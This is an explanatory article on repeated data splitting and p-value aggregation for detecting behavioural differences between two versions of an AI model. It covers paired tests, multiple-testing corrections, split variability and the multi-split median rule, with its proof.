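# Repeated data splitting and p-value aggregation for comparing two versions of an AI model

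## Comparing two model versions as a statistical test

Repeated data splitting with p-value aggregation is a statistical method for testing claims that an analyst formed by looking at the data. The analyst randomly divides the data into two parts, uses one part to choose what to test and the other to test it, repeats this many times with new random divisions, and combines the resulting p-values into one. The method suits comparisons between two versions of an AI model because the people comparing them often cannot say beforehand what might have changed.

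Developers often modify their models by fine-tuning them, training them on human feedback or editing particular facts. Each modification produces a new saved version, or checkpoint. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) defines a behavioural shift as a change in some measured behaviour that exceeds a threshold suited to the metric and the application. In the paper's hypothetical example, a medical assistant recommends emergency help in 90% of urgent cases before a modification and in 20% after it. A change that large is obvious without a statistical test, but most changes are smaller, and a developer may not know where to look for them. Regulators increasingly expect developers to identify what changed. Ciaperoni and colleagues point to rules in the EU, several US states and China that require providers of high-risk systems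 to document the effects of a substantial modification.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline for this kind of search in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. One language model reads paired responses from the two versions and proposes differences in plain English, and a second model tries to use each proposed difference to tell the versions apart on held-out prompts. When they compared Llama 3.1-8B with a version trained on the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1, the pipeline proposed 135 differences on one set of prompts, and about 108 of them passed the test. After a much narrower intervention that edited a model's stored knowledge, about 41 of 135 passed.

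Many model evaluations involve no statistical test. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) describes the usual practice as reporting one accuracy figure per model and declaring the higher one better. Chandrahas tested the gaps between adjacent models in a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps were indistinguishable from chance after correction for the 36 possible pairwise comparisons among the nine models. Since a single accuracy score on 14,042 questions can fail to separate two models, a search through hundreds of behaviours on a smaller suite needs more care.

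### Items, features and paired differences

Suppose a developer has two checkpoints and a suite of 600 prompts, ten on each of 60 source passages. Both checkpoints answer every prompt. The developer scores each response on 1,000 properties, such as whether the model refused, how long the response is, how often it hedges, and how it scores on an accuracy rubric. Each prompt is an item and each scored property is a feature. For a given item and feature, the paired difference is the score of checkpoint 2 minus the score of checkpoint 1, so each feature has 600 paired differences.

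This layout is common. The multilingual mathematics benchmark MGSM has 2,500 questions in 250 groups of ten, and the reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Results on items from the same passage may well be correlated, which will cause problems later. For now, we assume the 600 items are independent.

The developer does not care about these 600 prompts for their own sake. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and it is the average over that population that the analyst wants to know about. The null hypothesis for a feature is then that its mean paired difference over the population is zero. Write dᵢ for the paired difference on item i, d̄ for the average over the n items, and SE for the standard error, which measures how far d̄ would typically stray from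 the population mean through the luck of the draw:

SE = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

z = d̄ / SE

The z-score is the observed difference divided by its standard error. If the null hypothesis is true and there are several hundred independent items, the z-score closely follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

Suppose checkpoint 1 refuses 60 of the 600 prompts and checkpoint 2 refuses 84, a rise of four percentage points. Between the two checkpoints, 36 prompts went from answered to refused (a paired difference of +1), 12 went from refused to answered (−1), and 552 did not change (0). The mean difference has a standard error of 1.14 points, so z is 3.5.

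An analyst who had only the two totals would have to treat them as coming from separate sets of prompts. The standard error would then be 1.87 points and z only 2.1, from exactly the same responses. The formula for the variance of a difference accounts for the gap:

Var(s₂ − s₁) = Var(s₁) + Var(s₂) − 2 Cov(s₁, s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two checkpoints' scores on an item. Some prompts tend to elicit refusals from any model, but most do not. This variation between prompts increases the spread of each checkpoint's scores, but it cancels in the subtraction where both checkpoints respond to it in the same way. The unpaired calculation omits the covariance term, so it counts this shared variation as noise. If the two checkpoints' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. The correlation between two checkpoints of one model will often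 be higher than that, but not necessarily for every feature.

Pairing cannot remove the randomness in each response, because that randomness is independent between the checkpoints. A model sampled twice on the same prompt may refuse once and answer once. Miller recommends sampling several responses per item and averaging them, which reduces the variance from this randomness but not the variance from the choice of items.

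### p-values, significance level and power

In a two-sided test, which covers changes in either direction, the p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable lies at least as far from zero as the observed z-score. In the refusal example, the p-value is 0.0005 with pairing and 0.03 without it.

What makes such a number trustworthy is a property called validity. In the definition that Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, uses, a p-value P is valid if, whenever the null hypothesis is true,

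Pr(P ≤ u) ≤ u for every u between 0 and 1.

A p-value P is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability that P falls at or below any threshold between 0 and 1 is no greater than that threshold. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis when P is at or below a significance level α, commonly 0.05, so the probability of a false positive is at most α. The analyst must choose both the feature and α before seeing the results. If they scan 1,000 features, pick the one with the largest difference and compute its p-value in the ordinary way, that p-value is no longer valid.

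Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false, and it depends on how large the true change is. For a level of 5% and power of 80%, Miller's formula for the number of items needed to detect a mean difference δ is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² V / δ²

where V is the variance of the paired differences. With V = 1/9, the value he assumes in his worked example, detecting a change of three percentage points takes 969 items. Turned round, the same formula says that 600 items will reliably reveal a change of about 3.8 points. A two-point change in the running example would usually go unnoticed, and so a non-significant result there is poor evidence that nothing changed. Hemerik's reading is stricter still: an analyst who fails to reject makes no claim at all.

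### Testing 1,000 features at once

The discussion so far covers a single feature. Suppose the developer tests all 1,000 features at the 5% level and the two checkpoints do not differ on any of them. The expected number of false positives is about 50, because expectations add regardless of dependence between features. Dependence does change how much the count varies from one comparison to the next. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive among J features is 1 − (1 − α)^J, which at α = 0.05 is 64% for 20 features and above 99% for 100.

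False positives remain a problem even when some features really have changed. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 features changed and each test has 80% power. The developer can then expect 32 true findings and 48 false ones (5% of the remaining 960), so about 60% of the reported findings would be false.

Statisticians commonly use one of two error rates to define an acceptable level of false positives. Let V be the number of false positives and R the number of features reported as changed. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that V is at least 1. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of V/R, with the ratio set to zero when nothing is reported. FWER suits cases where a single wrong claim would have serious consequences, such as a public statement that an update made a model less safe. FDR suits screening, where people will follow up each finding and can tolerate a few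 false positives. If no feature changed, every report is false, so V/R is 1 whenever R is positive and the two rates are equal.

Bonferroni's rule controls the FWER. The analyst reports a feature only if its p-value is at most α/J, here 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. At most 1,000 null hypotheses are true, and each contributes at most 0.00005, so the FWER is at most 0.05 under any dependence between features. The stricter threshold lowers power. The z-score must exceed 4.06 instead of 1.96, and the smallest change that can be reliably detected with 600 items grows from 3.8 points to 6.7. Holm's method, a refinement that Hemerik also covers, needs no further assumptions and selects every feature that Bonferroni's rule does and sometimes more.

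Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a rule for controlling the FDR in 1995. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/J, and reports the features with the k smallest p-values. The cut-off becomes less strict as more features qualify. With 40 features on the list, it is 0.002, forty times the Bonferroni cut-off. Pope and colleagues applied this rule, at 5%, to the differences their pipeline proposed.

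*The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) gives a stricter version of the Benjamini–Hochberg rule for use when the dependence is unknown. It replaces α with α/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/J). For J = 1,000 features the sum is 7.49, so the Benjamini–Yekutieli rule at 5% is the same as the Benjamini–Hochberg rule at 0.67%.

| Rule, at 5% with 1,000 features | Error rate controlled | Cut-off for the smallest p-value | Cut-off for the 40th smallest | Dependence between features |
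|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | FWER | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | Any |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | FDR | 0.00005 | 0.002 | Independence, or positive regression dependence |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | FDR | 0.0000067 | 0.00027 | Any |

The choice of rule can determine whether the rise in refusals, with its p-value of just under 0.0005, is included. Bonferroni's rule excludes it. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule is sure to include it if at least ten features have p-values of 0.0005 or less, and the Benjamini–Yekutieli rule is sure to if at least 75 do.

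### Correlated features and the Benjamini–Hochberg rule

Features of a response are rarely independent. Longer answers contain more caveats, lists and factual claims, and a model that refuses more often will also write shorter answers. Whether the Benjamini–Hochberg rule is valid here therefore depends on what kinds of dependence between tests it allows.

An identity in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not* (Sun, 2026) helps explain how the rule controls the FDR. If the rule reports R features, of which V are false positives, its cut-off is τ = αR/J, so the share of false positives is V/R = αV/(Jτ). If a cut-off t is fixed in advance and the J₀ unchanged features have uniform p-values, an average of J₀t of those p-values fall below t. Replacing V with J₀τ in the identity then gives a false share of αJ₀/J, which is at most α. This substitution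 treats τ as fixed, although it depends on the data. The FDR is still exactly αJ₀/J when the p-values are independent. With dependent p-values, the comparisons in which unchanged features happen to produce many small p-values may also be the ones in which τ lands where V exceeds J₀τ, which pushes the false share above αJ₀/J.

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the bound αJ₀/J still holds under a condition called positive regression dependence. Roughly, the smaller the p-value of an unchanged feature, the smaller the other p-values must tend to be. One-sided tests on normally distributed scores meet this condition if no unchanged feature is negatively correlated with any other feature. A developer looking for unexpected changes wants two-sided tests, which may not meet the condition because a small p-value can come from either tail, and correlated scores shift in opposite directions depending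 on which tail it is.

For about twenty years, statisticians widely believed that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controlled the FDR for two-sided normal tests, whatever the correlations. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, disproved this with an argument that GPT-5.6 Pro produced after about 90 minutes. In his counterexample, 96% of the tests are true nulls, and a single hidden factor moves them in one direction and the real effects in the other. At a nominal level of 1%, the FDR then exceeds 1.04% once there are enough tests. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, found that some correlation patterns push the FDR of two-sided tests to about 6.3% at a nominal level of 5%. He also showed that the ratio of actual to nominal FDR grows without limit, though slowly, as the nominal level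 shrinks. *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (2026) proves an upper bound on the FDR of order α log(1/α), where α is the nominal level, regardless of the number of tests.

Mathematicians constructed these worst cases deliberately. Sun's simulations are closer to what a developer would meet, and the concern there is how much the false share varies. With 10,000 two-sided tests, 90% of them true nulls, a nominal level of 10% and a typical correlation of 0.1 between tests, the average false share was almost exactly the expected 9%. Its standard deviation was about five percentage points, compared with one point for independent tests. The FDR is an average over hypothetical repetitions of the whole comparison, but the developer has only one comparison, and a 14% false share in its list would not be unusual.

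For a screening list, the Benjamini–Hochberg rule seems a reasonable choice even with correlated two-sided tests, provided nobody reads the 5% as the share of false discoveries in that particular list. A proved guarantee under unknown dependence requires one of the other two rules, which are stricter. The factor of 7.49 is very likely more than real features require. Wang (2022), in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*, notes that no smaller factor works in general, but when every null hypothesis is true, the distribution that attains it is one that Benjamini and Yekutieli themselves call "quite bizarre".

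All three rules correct for the number of p-values but assume that each one is valid. That assumption is doubtful in the running example, because a developer who does not know what changed will look at the responses before deciding which features to test, or even which to define. The developer can choose features using a random half of the 600 items and test them on the other half, so that the test data do not influence the choice, but a different random split can give a different answer. The ten prompts on each passage also may not provide ten independent pieces of evidence. Can combining p-values over many random splits make such a comparison reliable, and what must be true of the items, the features and the null hypothesis for that to work?

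## Why data are split, and why one split is unreliable

Suppose the developer decides, before generating any responses, to compare the two checkpoints on refusals alone. The p-value from all 600 items is then valid, and setting some items aside would only weaken the test. The same is true of a list of 1,000 features written down in advance, as long as the developer corrects for all 1,000 tests.

Now suppose the developer reads the responses first and notices that checkpoint 2 seems to apologise more. They define a new feature, "apologises", and test it on the same 600 items. The same responses are then used both to suggest the hypothesis and to test it. Even if the two versions behave identically, the test will tend to support the hypothesis, because the developer chose it after noticing a chance excess of apologies. The same problem arises if they look at the results before deciding how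 many words make an answer "long", or if they train a classifier to tell the checkpoints apart and report its accuracy on its own training data. Statisticians call this double dipping. Bonferroni's rule cannot correct for it, because nobody can count the hypotheses the developer might have formed from different responses.

Splitting the data avoids the problem. Guo and Shah (2024), in *Rank-transformed subsampling*, describe the procedure as "hunt and test". The developer randomly divides the items into a selection half and a test half, searches the selection half in any way they like, and tests what they found on the test half. If the items are independent, the test half contains no trace of the search. Whatever the selection half looked like, the chosen hypothesis is fixed by the time the test begins, so for a true null hypothesis

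Pr(P ≤ u | selection half) ≤ u for every u between 0 and 1.

Since this holds for every possible selection half, it also holds on average over them, so the single-split p-value P is valid. If the developer tests 20 features on the test half, they need to correct for only 20 tests.

That lighter correction does not make up for the lost items. With the variance of 1/9 assumed earlier, 300 test items and a Bonferroni correction for 20 features, the smallest change that the developer can reliably detect is 7.4 percentage points. Testing all 1,000 features on all 600 items lowers this to 6.7 points, and the feature does not have to pass a selection step first. Splitting is therefore worse than testing everything if the developer could have listed the features beforehand, and is mainly useful for hypotheses that nobody could have listed.

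### From Moran to Wasserman and Roeder

In 1973, Patrick Moran proposed a test based on a single split of the data. Jacobovic (2021) recounts in *Simple sufficient condition for inadmissibility of Moran's single-split test* that Moran thought much of natural science already worked this way, with researchers noticing a pattern in a large body of evidence and then testing whether it is real. His test uses the first part of the data to find the direction in which a quantity seems to depart from its null value, and the second part to test for a departure in that direction only. Moran expected the narrower question to compensate for the smaller sample.

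Jacobovic proved that using part of the data to choose a test's direction and the rest to run it is not the best option for the mean of normally distributed data. Some other test at the same significance level is at least as powerful whatever the true mean, and more powerful for at least one value of it. In the running example, a developer who uses half the items to decide whether to test for a rise or a fall in refusals can reliably detect a change of about 4.8 points. The ordinary two-sided test on all 600 items can reliably detect a change of 3.8 points.

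In 1975, David Cox studied a search problem closer to the developer's. Measurements come in several groups, at most one of which has a mean above zero. The analyst uses part of the data to pick the group with the largest average and tests that group on the rest. *A note on data splitting with e-values* (Vovk, 2020) reproduces Cox's figures. With ten groups, a 1% significance level and a true mean four standard errors above zero, an analyst who uses 40% of the data for selection has a 64% chance of picking the right group and getting a significant result. The chance is 54% if 20% of the data is used for selection and 53% if 60% is. Testing the largest mean on all the data, with a correction for the ten groups, succeeds 82% of the time. Cox put the efficiency of splitting at about 80%, which is respectable for such a flexible method. But he also noted that two investigators could apply the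 same method to the same data and get different answers.

Wasserman and Roeder (2007), in *High-dimensional variable selection*, applied the idea to regressions with more candidate variables than observations, where ordinary significance tests are impossible. They select variables on one part of the data ("screening"), for instance with the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. They then run significance tests on the selected variables using another part of the data ("cleaning"). In the version used in later work, the analyst multiplies each p-value by the number of selected variables and gives every discarded variable a p-value of 1.

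The guarantee for this procedure requires the screening step to keep every variable that matters, with a probability approaching 1 as the sample grows. Otherwise an irrelevant variable can pick up the effect of a relevant one that is missing from the regression. A developer who tests each feature's mean difference separately does not need this condition. If the selection half misses a feature that changed, the developer misses that change, but the other p-values remain valid.

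### Hypotheses written by a language model

In Pope and colleagues' pipeline, a language model writes the hypotheses, so they could not have been listed beforehand. The pipeline first groups related prompts into contexts. The Persona prompts form 135 contexts, one for each behavioural trait, with 1,000 statements in each. BOLD, a collection of sentence openings from Wikipedia, forms 50 contexts, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, forms 15.

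Within each context, Pope and colleagues divide the prompts into a construction set and a validation set, which serve as the selection half and the test half. All responses to a given prompt go into the same set. Otherwise, very similar answers to one prompt could end up in both sets, and the test would no longer be on fresh data. This kind of dependence between the sets is called leakage.

GPT-5 writes each hypothesis after reading about 20 responses from each version, all from the construction set. A model from the Qwen3 family then tests the hypothesis on held-out data. It receives one prompt and response at a time, without a label showing which version produced the response, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the description of version 1 as opposed to version 2. Each hypothesis gets between 80 and 400 ratings, split equally between the two versions' responses.

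A one-sided Mann–Whitney test checks whether responses from version 1 tend to get higher ratings. It depends only on the ranks of the ratings, and its statistic is equivalent to the AUC, the probability that a random response from version 1 gets a higher rating than a random response from version 2, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule then determines which hypotheses pass. A hypothesis that passes has helped a model identify which version produced responses that were not used to write the hypothesis, but, as Pope and colleagues acknowledge, parts of it may still be inaccurate.

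To check that the pipeline could find a known difference, they compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the same model instructed to answer as a person with a particular trait, such as an interest in music or opposition to immigration. They tested 36 traits four times each, using prompts about the 35 other traits. On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed, and a judge model found that 65% of contexts yielded a hypothesis that identified the hidden trait. Every run had at least one such context. The pipeline recovered a few traits poorly. Only 10% of contexts revealed opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed even when instructed to.

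These differences were very large. The average AUC was 0.94, which is nearly seven standard errors above chance with 80 ratings per hypothesis. Almost any split would have led to the same conclusion, so the experiment is good evidence that the pipeline can describe a strong effect but provides little evidence about how it handles weak ones.

The three real interventions are more informative. Besides the reasoning distillation described earlier, Pope and colleagues examined a Llama 3 model after ten edits to its factual knowledge and a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the number of hypotheses that passed over three runs.

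| Intervention | Persona (135 hypotheses) | BOLD (50) | TruthfulQA (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 ± 2.5 | 25.3 ± 3.3 | 12.7 ± 1.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 ± 12 | 37.3 ± 3.4 | 12.7 ± 0.5 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10.0 ± 2.5 | 0.67 ± 0.9 |

Some findings would have been hard to guess. The edited model repeatedly digressed into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, probably because one of the ten edits had inserted Tirana, the Albanian capital, as an answer. The model that had unlearned Harry Potter more often left unrelated BOLD sentences blank or completed them vaguely. No hypothesis about this model passed on the Persona prompts, which is some reassurance about false positives.

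The p-values in the TruthfulQA column call for more caution than the others. Each version answered every Persona prompt once. TruthfulQA has only about 54 questions per context, and some of those go to the construction set, so Pope and colleagues generated between 20 and 100 responses per question to get enough ratings. Several responses to one question therefore enter the same test. The Mann–Whitney test assumes that ratings are independent. Splitting by prompt prevents leakage but does not make these ratings independent, so the p-values may overstate the evidence.

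The knowledge-editing result on the Persona prompts varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 12 around a mean of 41. Pope and colleagues still call their method highly reproducible, because differences between runs explain only 0.02% of the variance in AUC. That percentage reflects the stability of the mean AUC over all hypotheses, which was 0.592, 0.589 and 0.594 in the three runs. The mean can stay nearly constant even when many individual hypotheses cross the significance cut-off between runs.

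The spread of 12 does not measure the effect of the split either, because each run also produced new hypotheses and new ratings. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, and the counts do not show whether each run found the same behavioural differences. Isolating the effect of splitting would require keeping the responses fixed and changing only how they are divided into two sets.

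### The p-value lottery

In the refusal example, refusals rose by four points across the 600 items, with a z-score of 3.5. Suppose that every selection half leads the developer to suspect a rise in refusals and test for it on the other 300 items. The z-score on the test half averages about 2.5, because there are half as many items. The responses are the same in every split, but the z-score varies with how many of the 48 changed prompts land in the test half and in which direction they changed. About nine splits in ten give a one-sided p-value between 0.0002 and 0.09. If the developer tests only refusals, about one split in eight gives a p-value above 0.05. If they have selected 20 features and apply Bonferroni's rule, they report the rise in only about 30% of splits.

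Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann called this a "p-value lottery" in *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression* (2008). They plotted the p-values that one variable in a real dataset received over many random splits, and pointed out that an analyst who splits once is in effect drawing one of those values at random. According to *Finite Sample Hypothesis Tests for Stacked Estimating Equations* (2019), earlier researchers showed that Wasserman and Roeder's procedure can produce p-values from 0 to 1 on a single dataset.

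Published research has the same problem. Ritzwoller and Romano (2023), in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, re-ran several analyses from applied economics with different random splits. In one, the original researchers had used a lasso with cross-validation (repeated fitting on one part of the data and checking on another) to choose among 48 characteristics of 390 candidates in Sierra Leone. Across random partitions, the two most common results were keeping 14 characteristics and keeping none, each with a probability above 20%. The original researchers had guarded against this by combining 400 partitions, which Ritzwoller and Romano say is uncommon. In another example, the split determined whether an estimated treatment effect was statistically significant.

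A single-split p-value is still valid, provided the analyst accepts the first split, but an analyst who hopes for a significant result has a reason to try others. If there is no true change and the analyst tests the same feature on ten random halves of the data, the smallest of the ten one-sided p-values will be below 0.05 about 25% of the time. A reader who sees only that p-value cannot tell that the analyst tried other splits.

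Announcing the random seed beforehand would prevent this kind of selection, but the result would be just as arbitrary. Guo and Shah doubt that a finding should be called replicable if it depends on a particular seed.

### Why splits disagree most about moderate effects

Guo and Shah use a simple model to calculate how often two splits of the same data lead to different conclusions. Let T be the z-score from one split, and suppose that it is normally distributed with mean μ and variance 1. The mean μ is the true effect measured in standard errors of the test half, and it is zero under the null hypothesis. Any two splits of the same data give z-scores with correlation ρ. Each z-score can then be written as

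T = μ + √ρ Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) Z₁

where Z₀ and Z₁ are independent standard normal variables. Z₀ represents luck in the data and is the same for every split. Z₁ represents luck in the split and is drawn afresh each time.

The analyst rejects the null hypothesis if T exceeds a critical value c, which is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 5%. Once the data are fixed, so is Z₀, and each new split leads to rejection with probability

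q = Φ( (μ + √ρ Z₀ − c) / √(1 − ρ) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Two splits disagree if one rejects and the other does not, which has probability 2q(1 − q). This is close to zero when q is near 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of one half when q is one half. Averaging over Z₀ gives the overall probability of disagreement.

For a feature that stays the same from split to split, ρ is one half, because two random test halves of 300 items have about 150 items in common. The table shows the model's results for this case. The first column converts μ into percentage points for 300 test items with a variance of 1/9, and the last column shows the power of a test that averages the z-scores from a very large number of splits.

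| True change (points) | μ | Power of one split | Chance that two splits disagree | Power when averaging many splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 8% | 5% |
| 3.2 | 1.64 | 50% | 33% | 75% |
| 4.8 | 2.49 | 80% | 23% | 97% |
| 6.3 | 3.29 | 95% | 8% | Over 99% |

Two splits are most likely to disagree about significance when the true effect puts the average z-score at the critical value. When the effect is much smaller or larger, the z-scores vary just as much, but most fall on the same side of the critical value. At the peak, the probability of disagreement is arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the two splits' z-scores. This probability is one third for ρ = 0.5 and 44% for ρ = 0.2. Guo and Shah note that small positive correlations are not unusual in practice, and one would expect them when each selection half leads to a somewhat different hypothesis.

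Collecting more items shifts the problem to smaller effects but does not solve it. With 6,000 items instead of 600, splits would disagree most about changes of around one point instead of 3.2. At any sample size, a developer who tests hundreds of features is likely to have some whose effects fall in the range where splits often disagree.

Vovk found the same pattern by simulating Cox's search problem. He generated ten datasets for each setting and split each one 100 times, with 40% of the data going to selection. With two groups and a true mean four standard errors above zero, most of the p-values were below 0.01, so the choice of split seldom changed whether a result was significant at conventional levels. When the true mean was only two standard errors above zero, significance depended strongly on the split. Cox's analyst succeeds about half the time at the 10% level in that setting. With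 ten groups, the p-values varied substantially between splits at both true means.

The model may also explain why the knowledge-editing results of Pope and colleagues varied more than the distillation results. On the Persona prompts, the weakest hypothesis to pass had an AUC of about 0.59 for both interventions. The average passing hypothesis had an AUC of 0.74 for distillation, nearly three standard errors above that cut-off, but only 0.626 for knowledge editing, about one standard error above. Many of the knowledge-editing hypotheses were therefore so close to the cut-off that a new set of ratings could change whether they passed. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule amplifies such changes because its cut-off becomes stricter when fewer hypotheses qualify. Some of the variation could instead have come from using new hypotheses in each run.

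A single split also wastes power, as the last column of the table shows. At a true change of 3.2 points, one split detects the change half the time, and an average over many splits detects it three quarters of the time. For a feature fixed in advance, averaging only recovers the power lost by splitting, because the average over all possible splits is essentially the z-score from the whole sample. Averaging is more valuable when the hypotheses come from the selection halves and no whole-sample test is available. In Guo and Shah's model, averaging makes power initially rise 1/√ρ times as fast with effect size, or about 2.2 times as fast for ρ = 0.2. Averaging also makes the result depend far less on the random choice of splits. With ρ = 0.5, two analysts who each average 200 splits would disagree at most about 3% of the time.

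These figures assume that the analyst knows the correct critical value for the average. In the model, that value depends only on ρ, but real z-scores from different splits need not be jointly normal, even if each one is normal. Guo and Shah give the example of a test of whether several means are all zero, where the average over 200 splits is clearly not normal even in large samples. To combine many splits, an analyst therefore needs a rule that remains valid when the dependence between them is unknown.

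## The multi-split method, step by step

Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann proposed such a rule in *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression*, as part of a repeated version of Wasserman and Roeder's procedure. They designed it for regression, but it needs few changes to compare two checkpoints.

The developer starts with the paired differences for every feature and item, and fixes the number of splits, B, in advance. Dezeure, Bühlmann and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Inference*, give 50 or 100 as typical choices. For each split b from 1 to B, the developer then takes these steps:

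1. Randomly divide the items into a selection half and a test half. Both checkpoints' responses to an item go into the same half.
2. Using only the selection half, choose which features to test. Call the number of chosen features K_b.
3. Using only the test half, compute a p-value for each chosen feature from its mean paired difference.
4. Multiply each of these p-values by K_b, and replace any result above 1 with 1.
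5. Give every other feature a p-value of 1.

The multiplication in step 4 is Bonferroni's correction for the tests in that split. Each feature ends up with B adjusted p-values, which the developer combines into one.

All the splits reuse responses that the checkpoints have already produced, so extra splits require only more computing time. They can still take a lot of it if the selection step is slow. Dai, Shen and Pan (2022), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, test whether certain inputs help a neural network's predictions, which means training networks again for every split. They say that 3 to 10 splits are usual in large applications. A developer who uses a paid language model to write new hypotheses from each selection half similarly has to pay for that step again with every split.

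### Combining the p-values for one feature

Choose a number γ between 0 and 1, and let q(γ) be the γ-quantile of a feature's adjusted p-values, meaning the smallest value such that at least a share γ of them are at or below it. The combined p-value is

Q(γ) = min{1, q(γ)/γ}

With γ = 0.5, the combined p-value is twice the median. With an odd number of splits, the factor can be slightly smaller than 2. In its simulations, *MATCH* (2026), which tests hypotheses about complex data such as shapes, divides the median p-value by the exact share of p-values up to and including it. For five splits, this multiplies the third smallest p-value by 5/3.

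The analyst must choose γ before seeing the p-values, because trying several values and keeping the best one invalidates the result. Meinshausen and colleagues therefore offer an adaptive rule that searches for the best γ above a lower limit γmin and pays for the search with an extra factor:

P = min{1, (1 − log γmin) × the smallest Q(γ) for γ between γmin and 1}

The logarithm is the natural one. At their recommended limit of γmin = 0.05, the factor is 3.996, or about 4.

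Suppose that ten splits give one feature the adjusted p-values 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.08, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. A developer who used only one of these splits, picked at random, would have a 60% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. The table shows the values that both rules use.

| Share of splits γ | γ-quantile | Quantile divided by γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
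| 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| 0.3 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.040 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.050 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.114 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.667 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

Twice the median is 0.04 if the median is taken as the fifth smallest value. Most software would average the fifth and sixth values instead, making twice the median 0.05, which is also valid but slightly more cautious. The adaptive rule multiplies the smallest number in the last column, 0.010, by 3.996, which also gives 0.04.

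The two rules agree here but rely on different splits. If the smallest p-value had been 0.002 instead of 0.001, the adaptive result would have doubled to 0.08 and twice the median would not have changed. If the fifth had been 0.03, twice the median would have risen to 0.06 and the adaptive result would have stayed at 0.04. The adaptive rule depends on a single split here only because there are so few splits. With 50 splits and γmin = 0.05, it does not use the two smallest p-values.

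At the 5% level, twice the median rejects the null hypothesis if at least half of the adjusted p-values are 0.025 or less. The adaptive rule rejects it if, for some γ above 0.05, at least a fraction γ of the adjusted p-values are γ/80 or less. At γ = 0.5, this threshold is 0.00625, much stricter than 0.025. The adaptive rule works better when the evidence is strong but appears in only some splits. For example, if the developer selects a feature in 30% of the splits, its median adjusted p-value is 1. Twice the median then cannot detect the feature, but the adaptive rule can if the adjusted p-values in those splits are all 0.00375 or less.

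### Why the rule is valid

To prove the result for a fixed γ, let P₁, …, P_B be the p-values from the B splits for a feature that did not change. Let π(u) be the share of these p-values at or below u, and let α be a significance level below 1.

1. Q(γ) ≤ α exactly when π(αγ) ≥ γ. The combined value is at most α if the γ-quantile is at most αγ, which means that at least a share γ of the p-values are at most αγ.
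2. Pr(π(αγ) ≥ γ) ≤ E[π(αγ)]/γ. This is Markov's inequality: the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches γ is at most its mean divided by γ.
3. E[π(αγ)] = [Pr(P₁ ≤ αγ) + … + Pr(P_B ≤ αγ)]/B. The mean of a share is the average of the individual probabilities.
4. Pr(P_b ≤ αγ) ≤ αγ for every split, because each single-split p-value is valid.
5. Therefore Pr(Q(γ) ≤ α) ≤ αγ/γ = α.

The argument holds under any dependence between the splits. Line 3 is true even if all the splits give the same p-value, because expectations add regardless of dependence. Dezeure and colleagues accordingly state the result as a general lemma about any B valid p-values for one hypothesis. Only line 4 uses anything about the data. If related items make the single-split p-values too small, line 4 fails, and running more splits does not fix it.

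A simple majority vote across splits does not guarantee a false positive rate of at most 5%. In the example, six of ten splits gave p-values below 0.05. By the inequality used in the proof, the probability of at least six such results for an unchanged feature could be as high as 0.05/0.6, or 8.3%.

The factor of 2 for the median cannot be smaller if the dependence between splits is unknown. Suppose exactly half of the splits give a p-value of 0.025 or less in 5% of datasets, and none do in the other datasets. Each split then has a 2.5% chance of such a p-value, the most that a valid p-value allows, and twice the median is at most 0.05 in 5% of datasets. Random halves of real data are unlikely to behave like this. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) notes that rules that guard against the worst-case dependence are conservative in most situations. In the normal model from the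 previous section, with a correlation of one half between splits, twice the median of many one-sided p-values falls below 0.05 in only about 0.3% of datasets where nothing changed.

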